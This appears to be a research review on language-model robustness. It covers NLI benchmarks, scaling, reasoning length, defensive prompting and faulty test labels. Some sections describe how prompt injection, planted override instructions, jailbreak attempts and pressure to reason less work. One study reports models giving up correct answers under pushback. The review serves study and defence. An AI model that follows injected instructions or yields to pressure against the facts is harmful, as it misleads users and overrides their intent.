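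### Similar NLI scores, different weaknesses

*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) compared five models trained on MNLI. ESIM is an older design that learned from MNLI alone. The others are two sizes of BERT and two of MT-DNN, a version of BERT with extra training on nine language tasks. One of the tests uses MNLI pairs altered by adding misspellings, adding an empty phrase such as "and true is true", or replacing a word with its opposite.

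| Model | MNLI | Altered MNLI pairs | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| BERT, base | 84.2% | 74.3% | 11.7% |
| MT-DNN, base | 84.2% | 73.7% | 12.4% |
| BERT, large | 85.8% | 77.2% | 10.1% |
| MT-DNN, large | 86.7% | 77.1% | 11.0% |

Models with higher MNLI scores got more of the altered pairs right, as in *Safetywashing*. But all five models lost between 10% and 12.4% of their accuracy. The strongest lost the same share as the weakest, so by this measure its nearly ten points of extra NLI accuracy did not make it more robust. The drop rates are approximate because they compare the ordinary MNLI test set with an average over several kinds of alteration.

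Chien and Kalita also ran the models on HANS, the test set on which repeated words mislead a model that relies on word overlap. This table gives accuracy on the pairs for which "entailment" is the wrong answer:

| Model | Same words in any order | A run of consecutive words | A complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| BERT, base | 54.7% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| MT-DNN, base | 73.0% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
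| BERT, large | 83.4% | 31.4% | 44.7% |
| MT-DNN, large | 88.1% | 31.2% | 22.9% |

The four BERT-type models were within 2.5 points of one another on MNLI but more than 33 points apart in the first column. The ranking also changes from column to column. MT-DNN large was the best when the words could come in any order, but BERT large got about twice as many complete-clause pairs right. Every model failed on sentences with "or", rejecting invalid inferences no more than 3% of the time. For example, "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" doesn't entail that the actor helped the lawyers.

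Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the original HANS study, a BERT model with the same MNLI score of 84% got only 16% of the pairs in the first column right, whereas Chien and Kalita's got 54.7%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how this can happen in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small component that turns BERT's output into a label.

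The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and two copies chose the same label for 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, their scores were similar to one another in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, where the same words in a different order can mislead the model, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. Even on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", one copy got none right and another got 66.2%. On one of the 30 narrower categories in HANS, scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

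Chien and Kalita's base BERT therefore scored near the top of the range from 100 runs. They report one result per model, so another run might have widened or closed the gap between BERT and MT-DNN. The larger models' advantage is less likely to be luck, since no base model came near 83%, but luck can't be ruled out without knowing how much the larger models' scores vary between runs.

The 100 copies had the same size, design and training data, so none of those can explain the spread on HANS. Their MNLI scores can't explain it either, because the best and worst were only 1.2 points apart. That narrow range also means the experiment couldn't have revealed a link that appears when NLI accuracy rises by 10 or 20 points.

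The result could also mean either that robustness is separate from inference skill or that MNLI accuracy didn't reflect a real difference in skill, since a copy that can tell who visited whom is arguably better at inference than one that can't. The second interpretation seems at least as plausible, because models can easily score well on MNLI by relying on word overlap. In either case, a study that measures inference skill by MNLI accuracy can miss large differences in how models respond to a misleading pair.

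### Does size help by itself?

Larger models tend to have higher NLI scores, so size could produce a correlation between inference skill and robustness even if the skill had no effect on robustness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied size directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their results come from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same public collection of text, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each model to classify text, then attacked it by adding a string to the end of the input. The strings were mostly computer-generated rather than rewordings a person might write, so the results are indirect evidence about natural-language attacks. Howe and colleagues counted only the items a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that high initial accuracy would not be mistaken for robustness.

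Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. In judging film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spotting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a third task, deciding whether the first word of a text is longer than the second.

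Clean accuracy doesn't explain the contrast. Between the smallest and the largest model, it rose from at least 86.1% to at least 95.5% on the film reviews and from 87.6% to 96.0% on the word lengths. The models improved by about the same amount on both tasks but became harder to attack on only one. Results for the newer Qwen2.5 family were also mixed, with some benefit from size on two of the four classification tasks.

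Size did help models learn from attacks. In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, adds the successful and unsuccessful attempts with their correct labels to the training data, and repeats. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more computation overall, because each round takes more. Models that were more robust at the start remained so, but the gap did not widen.

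Larger models also generalized better to a slightly different attack. After training on attack strings at the end of the text, they resisted strings placed 90% of the way through more reliably than small models did. The training did not reliably protect models of any size against strings at the beginning.

Qwen2.5 models that had gone through safety training became steadily harder to trick into answering harmful requests as their size increased. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is because larger models benefit more from safety training. If so, someone comparing released models could mistake an effect that depends on safety training for an effect of size, or of any skill that comes with size.

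### One robustness or several?

If better inference gave a model general resistance to confusing text, different kinds of robustness should improve together. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) examined whether resistance to attacks is connected to performance on unfamiliar material, here product reviews from an online shop and medical diagnosis. The researchers tested two remedies on three older models to see whether a remedy for one weakness also helped with the other.

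One remedy is to have the model check the text for suspicious words and clean it up before answering. With Llama 2 13B, this raised accuracy on the product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5% but lowered it on attacked film-review prompts from 77.4% to 58.3%. Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, improved from 80.7% to 84.7% on the product reviews and from 80.2% to 85.5% on the attacked prompts. Across all the tests, the two kinds of robustness were positively correlated in Mixtral, negatively correlated in Llama 2 13B, and uncorrelated in Llama 2 7B.

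Yang and colleagues say their conclusion isn't definite. Each pairing of tests contributes only three or four results, and the figures from Llama 2 13B depend heavily on the single bad result with the attacked prompts. Harm from a clumsy remedy also doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks general robustness, because it may have damaged texts it could have read without difficulty. The study still gives reason to doubt that one robustness score can substitute for another.

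*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from a large public competition to attack AI agents, where more capable models weren't necessarily more resistant.

### What else differs between models

Developers usually change several things at once when they release a better model, and at least three of these changes could affect robustness independently of inference skill.

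Model size is the most visible confounder. Larger models scored higher on NLI in the results of Madaan and colleagues and lost fewer points in those of Srivastava and colleagues, so comparing large and small models can't separate the effect of size from that of inference skill.

Training data can matter even between models of the same size. Srivastava and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B scored over 35 points higher on GSM8K than a Mistral model of about the same size, which they attribute mainly to Qwen's much larger training set and the training that followed. Data can also affect robustness more directly. Cuong, Le and Le (2024) measured 13 properties of the datasets used to train models such as BERT and RoBERTa for particular tasks. A simple statistical model could predict from these properties alone how often attacks would succeed. In the image experiments of Taori and colleagues, only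 larger and more varied training data raised classifiers above the line on several natural tests, though some classifiers trained on a hundred times the usual data gained nothing.

Post-training is any training a model gets after it has learned to continue text, such as training to follow instructions. Srivastava and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 3B before and after this stage. Its GSM8K score rose from 77.9% to 84.7%, and its score drop on GSM-Plus shrank from 17.5 points to 16.4. The two versions have the same size and the same original training data, so post-training alone changed both numbers. Post-training may have improved the model's reasoning, or only its ability to give an answer in the expected form.

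None of these studies isolates NLI skill. The 100 copies of BERT come closest to holding everything else fixed, but their measured skill hardly varied. A better study would use many models with the same size and original training data but widely different NLI scores, measured on items with few shortcuts. Researchers would then attack the models on another task, such as arithmetic, and check whether those with higher NLI scores also had higher effective robustness. Until someone does this, comparisons between models are good evidence that capable models answer more altered questions correctly, but only weak evidence that inference skill is the reason. Experiments that change how a single model reasons or is trained avoid many of these confounders because they compare the model with itself.

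## Does longer reasoning or training on inference make a model more robust?

If a tester gives one model the same questions twice and changes only how long it reasons, the model's size, its training data and its developer's other choices stay the same. Any difference between the two scores then comes from the reasoning length or from chance.

The tester can still go wrong. The change may do more than intended, as when a prompt that demonstrates careful reasoning also shows the model what form the answer should take. The model may also get better at the task without getting more robust, so a simple check compares its gains with and without the attack:

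gain in robustness = gain in accuracy under attack − gain in clean accuracy

A fall in clean accuracy also makes this figure larger, so it is only useful alongside both scores.

Longer reasoning at answer time does not change the trained model, so it can only help the model make fuller use of the inference skill it already has, whereas training can change that skill.

### Explanations in the prompt

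One simple way to make a model reason is to show it worked examples with explanations. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models eight worked examples before each question. In the plain version, each example was a labelled pair of texts. In the other, each example also included a short explanation of the label, and the model wrote its own explanation with its answer. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the explanations in the examples, after seeing one human-written explanation for each label.

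The eight test datasets were designed to make models give wrong answers. Seven were NLI sets, including HANS and ANLI, and the eighth tested whether models could tell if two questions mean the same thing. With explanations, accuracy on the eight sets rose by more than six points on average, with gains ranging from about 3.5 points for Llama 2 70B to about 10 for GPT-3.5.

Accuracy on ordinary items often rose too. The table compares accuracy on SNLI with average accuracy on the seven harder NLI sets for two of the models. Zephyr is a small downloadable model. In the rows marked "similar examples", a program searched the training data for worked examples resembling each question, and these examples had no explanations.

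| Model | Prompt | SNLI | Seven harder NLI sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | plain examples | 67.1% | 57.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | with explanations | 74.2% | 63.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | similar examples | 79.9% | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | plain examples | 71.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | with explanations | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | similar examples | 77.4% | 59.5% |

Explanations made GPT-3.5 more robust, since it gained 8.4 points on the harder sets and only 3.6 on SNLI. Zephyr gained about 7 points on both, so it got better at NLI overall without becoming more robust.

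The similar examples raised Zephyr's SNLI score by nearly 13 points, more than explanations did, but raised its score on the harder sets by only 2.5. GPT-3.5 gained 5.5 points on SNLI and lost about 2 on the harder sets. A higher NLI score therefore doesn't guarantee more robustness, even within one model. The likely reason is that a model can copy the label of a similar example without working out what follows from the text, which would raise its score without making it better at inference.

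He and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have worked as well. When they paired each explanation with the wrong example, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations at all. Longer explanations weren't better. Without a human example to follow, GPT-3.5 wrote long and sometimes inconsistent explanations. Mistral 7B averaged 46.4% across all the test sets with these and 56.2% with shorter ones of about 27 tokens.

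Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested a more demanding version on newer models. Their worked examples contained an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones, and the model had to argue for each label before choosing the best-supported one. The last two columns of the table show averages over their eight harder datasets, seven for NLI and one for paraphrases.

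| Model | SNLI, plain | SNLI, all labels explained | Harder sets, plain | Harder sets, all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8% | 82.7% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2% | 84.0% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5% | 80.5% | 70.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |

All five models improved on the harder sets, but four got worse on SNLI. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 1.9 points on the harder sets and lost 7.1 on SNLI, so the gap between its scores shrank mainly because it did worse on ordinary items. GPT-4o did much better, gaining 4.8 points and losing 0.7, although it also lost 4.8 points on an ordinary set of paraphrases.

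The method seems to work by making the model check more carefully what the text supports. In one ANLI item, the premise gave details of an American football player's career but didn't state when it ended. When GPT-4o explained only one label, it answered "neutral" because the date was missing. When it had to explain every label, it calculated the date from the details and answered correctly.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step gave much of the benefit, even without explanations in the prompt. On ANLI, it averaged 64.4% with plain examples, 68.8% when asked to think step by step, and 70.9% with all labels explained. It evidently had some inference skill that it didn't use when it answered straight away.

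Most of the harder sets share ANLI's weakness as a robustness test, so a higher score could simply reflect better inference on difficult questions.

### When one of the sources is false

Questions with attached reference passages separate robustness from difficulty more cleanly, because a tester can corrupt one passage without changing the question. Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, gave 18 models ten passages per question and corrupted the last one. In one attack, the corrupted passage contained instructions meant to override the user's. In the other, it contained made-up facts supporting a wrong answer.

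Their defence adds a short piece of reasoning. The prompt numbers the passages, and its worked examples first list which passages are relevant, then which are reliable, and only then give an answer. Here are GPT-4o's results on 100 questions from each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Prompt | No attack | Overriding instructions | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | standard | 60% | 3% | 49% |
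| Natural Questions | defensive | 63% | 50% | 58% |
| RealTime QA | standard | 66% | 10% | 39% |
| RealTime QA | defensive | 69% | 52% | 55% |

Across the 18 models, accuracy under the more harmful attack rose by an average of 27.5 points on Natural Questions and 19.9 on RealTime QA. Clean accuracy rose by only about 1.3 points, so nearly all of the improvement was in robustness.

Models that already coped well gained little accuracy from the defensive prompt. On RealTime QA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy under the worse attack was 63% with either prompt. But the defensive prompt did make it repeat the attacker's answer less often. On Natural Questions, that answer appeared in up to 45% of its replies with the standard prompt and up to 13% with the defensive one. Accuracy doesn't measure this improvement, because Wang and colleagues count a reply as correct if it mentions a right answer anywhere.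 A reply that also repeats the attacker's answer counts as both correct and fooled.

It is unclear how much of this is due to reasoning. The defensive prompt instructs the model to look for reliable passages, and one of its worked examples shows an unreliable passage being rejected, so a model could benefit from the warning alone. The experiment is good evidence that a structured check for false sources helps, but not that longer reasoning would help without one.

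### More time for the same model

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran a more controlled test on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models, varying only how much the models reasoned. They didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

In the mathematics tests, the prompt contained a problem and a marked section that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that section. Depending on the test, the attacker won if the model answered with 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the section with examples of the desired mistake. In another, a language model wrote the attack and had up to 25 tries, revising it after seeing how the last one had failed.

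More reasoning made both attacks less successful. When the attacker supplied a fixed number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased, but it didn't always fall from the start. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the success rate was low with very little reasoning, then rose, then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think a model needs to do some reasoning to carry out the attacker's goal at all.

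The pattern was similar when the model answered questions from a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack stopped working in most settings.

Longer reasoning helped less against attacks on refusals. Forty people tried to make o1-preview produce forbidden content at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between all took about 16. When it was unclear whether a request broke the rules, extra reasoning often made no difference. An automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it looked innocent, so that a helpful answer no longer clearly broke the model's policy. The fault there lies at least partly in the rule or the grading, which more reasoning can't be expected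 to fix.

There were two further exceptions. First, an attacker can sometimes persuade a model to reason less, which made o1-mini much easier to fool and o1-preview somewhat easier. Second, at all but the lowest level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of items with the longest reasoning than on items with a typical amount.

The last finding concerns differences within a reasoning level, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results. The tester chooses the level, so differences between levels show the effect of reasoning. Within a level, the length of the reasoning depends partly on the item, and a confusing item could cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. Zaremba and colleagues describe some of these long passages as unproductive loops. A tester who only compared long replies with short ones could conclude that reasoning does harm when it usually helps.

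### Who can see the reasoning?

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 downloadable models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They capped the reasoning at lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. A model that reached the limit had to answer immediately. If a model stopped reasoning before the limit, the program added "Wait" to make it continue.

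Their results mostly agree with OpenAI's when judged by final answers. One test placed an unrelated instruction inside the material the model was working on and told the model not to follow it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret also rose, from about 60% to 80%. On harmful requests, more reasoning made little difference to any of the models.

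Some of this improvement may arise because the lowest setting is so restrictive. A model that has learned to reason at length may do badly when it has to answer after 100 tokens, even if reasoning beyond a few thousand tokens adds little.

The studies disagree over what counts as a failure. OpenAI's study assumed that attackers see only the final answer, but many downloadable models also show their reasoning. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text too, longer reasoning made models look much less robust. On the planted instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model's robustness fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

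Their explanation starts from simple probability. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, then over L tokens

chance of at least one slip ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. Real models may not have the same risk at every token, but a longer text gives a secret more places to appear.

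This objection is weak when the attacker wants a wrong answer. If a model writes "the passage tells me to answer 42, but I should ignore it" and then answers correctly, the attack has failed. Wu and colleagues themselves say that failures that appear only in the reasoning matter less for planted instructions, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. Their objection is much stronger when the attacker wants a secret that appears in the reasoning.

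Longer reasoning can also make a model less safe if the model can act before it finishes reasoning, because a correct final answer doesn't undo an earlier mistake such as sending the wrong email. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write requests to outside programs into their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided every unsafe request with a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% of them with 8,000.

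### What reasoning doesn't protect against

Both studies mostly tested whether a model would follow an explicit rule, such as ignoring a marked section. Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs: the ability to tell instructions from data, a clear rule, knowledge of the rule, and the ability to apply it to an unfamiliar case. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the last.

Longer reasoning helps little or not at all with ordinary misspelt questions, which contain no rule to apply, and it won't necessarily correct a number the model has misread. Chain of thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses from damaged words and spacing by less than half a point in *Brittlebench*, and keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more with thinking on than off.

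Reasoning can fail to protect a model even from irrelevant sentences, which seem like an easier case because the model can work out that it should ignore them. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, a method that searches for such sentences on a cheaper model and then tries them on stronger ones. It found sentences, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, that made reasoning models more likely to fail across different mathematics problems. The paper reports that CatAttack raised the chance of a wrong answer by more than 300%.

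How much a 300% increase in errors matters depends on the original error rate. If a model gets 2% of the problems wrong, the increase raises its error rate to 8%, and it still answers 92% correctly. The result is therefore consistent with newer models ignoring most irrelevant sentences in school problems. But it also shows that a search can find irrelevant sentences that do cause errors, and that the same sentences can work on several models.

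### Standing by an answer

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests how models respond to pressure over several turns, rather than to added facts. It compares different models, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning than the experiments on o1, but its models are newer.

Nine reasoning models answered 700 multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge. After each correct answer, the model received eight follow-up messages in random order. Some only asked whether it was sure. Others were rude or emotional, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, or suggested a specific wrong answer. None gave a reason to think the first answer was wrong. The table shows five of these models and GPT-4o, the only ordinary instruction-tuned model in the comparison. The last column counts the questions on which a model gave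 at least one wrong answer after these messages.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct under pressure, average | Gave way at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 30 of 621 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 33 of 578 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 103 of 640 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 260 of 643 |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 347 of 664 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported |

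The follow-ups covered only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so the second column of percentages is the share of those answers that the model kept under pressure. Li and colleagues suggest that some models were more accurate under pressure than at first because they used the extra turns to correct their mistakes. The counts don't support this, since the follow-ups included no initial mistakes to correct.

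Eight of the nine reasoning models were significantly steadier than GPT-4o, by a modest 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations, on a score that penalises early lapses more heavily. Claude 4.5, the exception, had the highest initial accuracy but gave way on more than half of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 was barely better than GPT-4o on that score and no better on average accuracy. Reasoning is not enough to make a model stand by its answers, and the developers' other training may matter as much.

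Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective message against every model. Claiming to be an expert was usually the least effective. Li and colleagues suggest that proposing an answer may work because the model no longer has to find an alternative, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that a large lead over the other options protects an answer. After reasoning, the models' confidence in their final answers averaged 93.5% and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Under pressure, the least confident third of the correct answers changed 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the most confident third. Li and colleagues suspect that writing a fluent justification can itself raise a model's confidence. If so, a large lead after reasoning may be a less reliable sign of good inference than a large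 lead before it.

### Reasoning without words

Some newer systems do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of written words. This "latent" reasoning is faster because about ten lists can replace a long written chain. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary chain of thought in small models. The most useful comparisons were between pairs built on the same original model.

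CODI is a latent-reasoning version of Llama 3.2 1B, and CoLaR is a latent-reasoning system built on a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The attack added five tokens before a GSM8K problem. The last column is the performance drop rate.

| Model | How it reasons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | in words | 40.7% | 25.3% | 38% |
| CODI | in latent steps | 56.0% | 3.9% | 93% |
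| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | in words | 77.3% | 61.4% | 21% |
| CoLaR | in latent steps | 27.3% | 0.2% | 99% |

CODI was better than Llama at the unaltered problems but far worse under attack, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain its fragility. The attack used the models' internal calculations to choose tokens that needn't form readable text, so it wasn't a natural-language attack. Chen and colleagues also tested readable, irrelevant context containing numbers, and the latent-reasoning models were again more fragile than the ones that reason in words.

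It is less clear why reasoning in words helps. A written chain is longer, and each step ends in a choice of specific tokens, which may stop a small disturbance from growing. But the two kinds of model were also trained differently, and a search that uses internal calculations may work less well when a long written chain separates the question from the answer.

### Judging by inference instead of similarity

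The experiments so far changed how a model used its inference skill. To test whether the skill itself affects robustness, researchers have to change what a model learns to do.

Chen and Eger (2023) came close to testing this in *MENLI*, a study of programs that score machine-written translations and summaries by comparing them with a reference text. Many such programs measure how similar the two texts are in meaning. Chen and Eger instead built theirs from NLI models, which judge whether one text follows from the other.

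Suppose the reference is "The train arrives at 3:50". A grader that relies on similarity may score "The train arrives at 4:10" higher than "It gets in at ten to four", because the wrong answer shares more words with the reference than the correct paraphrase does. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies the wrong answer as contradicting the reference and the paraphrase as following from it.

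Chen and Eger attacked graders with choices of this kind and found that NLI-based graders were much more robust than recent similarity-based ones. The comparison is nearly a direct test of the link between inference skill and robustness, because both kinds do the same job and differ mainly in the judgement they learned to make. It tests sensitivity as well as stability, since a good grader has to ignore the harmless rewording and react to the changed time.

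However, the test favours NLI, because NLI models learn to spot contradictions like the ones these attacks plant in a text. The result is weak evidence that the same models would cope with typing errors. On ordinary translation benchmarks, the NLI graders did worse than the best existing graders. Combining the two kinds improved both robustness and ordinary performance, which suggests that each caught errors the other missed.

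### Does the training carry over?

A developer can also train a model on the attacks themselves. *LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) generated NLI items from rules of logic such as *modus tollens*, by which "if it rained, the match was off" and "the match was on" together imply that it didn't rain. The attacks succeeded about 53% of the time on average, which suggests that the models often couldn't apply the rules or applied them inconsistently. Adding the generated items to a model's training data made it less vulnerable to such attacks.

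That is useful if attackers keep to the same logical forms. It is weaker evidence that the model became better at inference in general, because it could have learned little beyond recognising those forms. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on HANS-like pairs, it learned to recognise the forms in the training data and also improved somewhat on others.

The difficulty is built into the method. Ordinary training looks for a model f that makes the average error on texts x with correct answers y as small as possible. Adversarial training, as Zaremba and colleagues set it out, looks for a model that does well on the worst version of each text:

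choose f to minimise the average of max error(f(t(x)), y), over all changes t in a set T

T is a set of answer-preserving changes that the developer must choose in advance. The formula doesn't imply any protection against changes outside T, so such protection depends on what the model happens to learn. The larger models that Howe and colleagues tested did learn some, to a limited extent.

Training and longer reasoning may also work better together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. It reports that reasoning consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and that model size didn't explain the difference. Even light training on attacked data could therefore make later reasoning more effective.

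The proposal fits the idea that reasoning draws on skills a model already has. A model can use extra time to check for a misleading passage if it has learned to recognise one. Otherwise, it may just build a longer argument on that passage. If this idea is right, extra reasoning would help least against attacks made of parts the model has never seen, which training on known attacks also leaves uncovered.

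## When is the test item at fault?

Robustness scores are valid only if each item has one correct answer, the tester knows it, and a model has to understand the text to find it. Many items don't meet these conditions, which can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on the fault.

### Edits that change the correct answer

TextFooler, which swaps words for supposed synonyms, attacked a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One review said that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed the ending to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, though many readers would also have judged the altered review negative.

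In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) re-examined two published attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people whether the edits preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider acceptable. Jin and colleagues, who built TextFooler, had instead asked whether the original and edited sentences were similar. That test is easier to pass, because sentences that differ by one word can look similar even if the word reverses the meaning.

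Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter checks. Swapped words and edited sentences had to be much closer in meaning to the originals, and a grammar checker rejected any edit that introduced an error. The table shows how people rated the edits and how often the attack on BERT succeeded.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved, original checks | Meaning preserved, strict checks | Attack success, original checks | Attack success, strict checks |
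|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in attack success came from the check on individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that check, the success rate on SNLI rose from 7.2% to 69.8%. Removing the grammar check raised it only to 9.0%.

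A strict filter also rejects fair edits, including some that change the meaning but not the answer, so its results don't show that nine in ten of TextFooler's original successes were invalid. The rate of valid attacks on SNLI is probably between the two extremes, as is the 34.5% that Zheng and Zhu found by counting only attacks that people confirmed.

Lenient checks can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported that their attack had a higher success rate than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both attacks' search methods, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

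In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a model by replacing words in film reviews, under strict instructions to keep the edits valid. Their edited reviews were about as natural and grammatical as those produced by four programs under similar constraints. Some of the awkwardness in the programs' edits may therefore come from the task of replacing words one at a time.

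This fault usually makes models look fragile, but it also raises the scores of rigid ones. A classifier that still called the "baffling" film positive would get credit for resisting the attack. To detect the fault, testers can have people answer both versions without knowing which is altered, and discard the item if their answers differ. Similar filtering removed most of AdvGLUE's candidates.

### Labels that people dispute

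Some items are unfair before anyone edits them, because people don't agree on the answer. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. They called the collection ChaosNLI. To keep out careless workers, they started everyone on easy items, mixed more of these into the real work, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

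In one premise, a person is gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute. The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." The official label is entailment, decided by a three-to-two vote. The 100 new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. Someone gliding under a parachute is coming down safely, which supports entailment, but "falling to safety" suggests an escape from danger that the premise doesn't mention.

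A model that answers "neutral" here gets no credit, although half the annotators gave the same answer. If a model leans slightly towards entailment and a rewording that keeps the meaning changes its answer to neutral, the tester records a successful attack. The model has been inconsistent, but both answers are defensible, so this is a much milder fault than getting an arrival time wrong.

When only five annotators label such items, the official label depends partly on luck. On another ChaosNLI item, 56 people chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral. A random sample of five people from a population split this way would have a majority for neutral about 39% of the time.

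Sometimes most people disagree with the official label. One premise describes a woman wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items in ChaosNLI and 32% of the MNLI items. ChaosNLI covers only the most disputed items, but these changes amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. A model that always agreed with the majority of 100 people would get at least that share of the official labels wrong.

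Models from 2020 correctly answered about 90% of the items with the most human agreement and about 50% of those with the least. The remaining errors on a nearly solved NLI test are therefore mostly on items people disagree about, as Madaan and colleagues later found with Llama 3.1's mistakes.

Poor labels can also hide a model's weakness. On the disputed MNLI items, RoBERTa matched the old labels 67.4% of the time. On a sample of those items, the majority choice of a new group of 100 people matched the old labels 66% of the time, so RoBERTa looked as good as the crowd. But the crowd matched the new labels 86% of the time, and RoBERTa only 63.5%. One possible reason for the gap is that RoBERTa had trained on labels collected in the old way. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that a model can learn from training data how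 annotators tend to label items, and so beat individual people who report only their own judgement.

Carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement between annotators. *Distributed NLI* (2021) examined 100 items with 100 labels each and found more than ten plainly wrong labels on only four of them. An item can also be unclear even when a few annotators agree on it. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) describes an MNLI item with a premise about wax models on display in a museum and the hypothesis that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators all chose neutral. When new annotators labelled the item and explained their choices, 73% of the weight went to neutral and 23% to entailment. One new annotator reasoned that museums usually attract many visitors.

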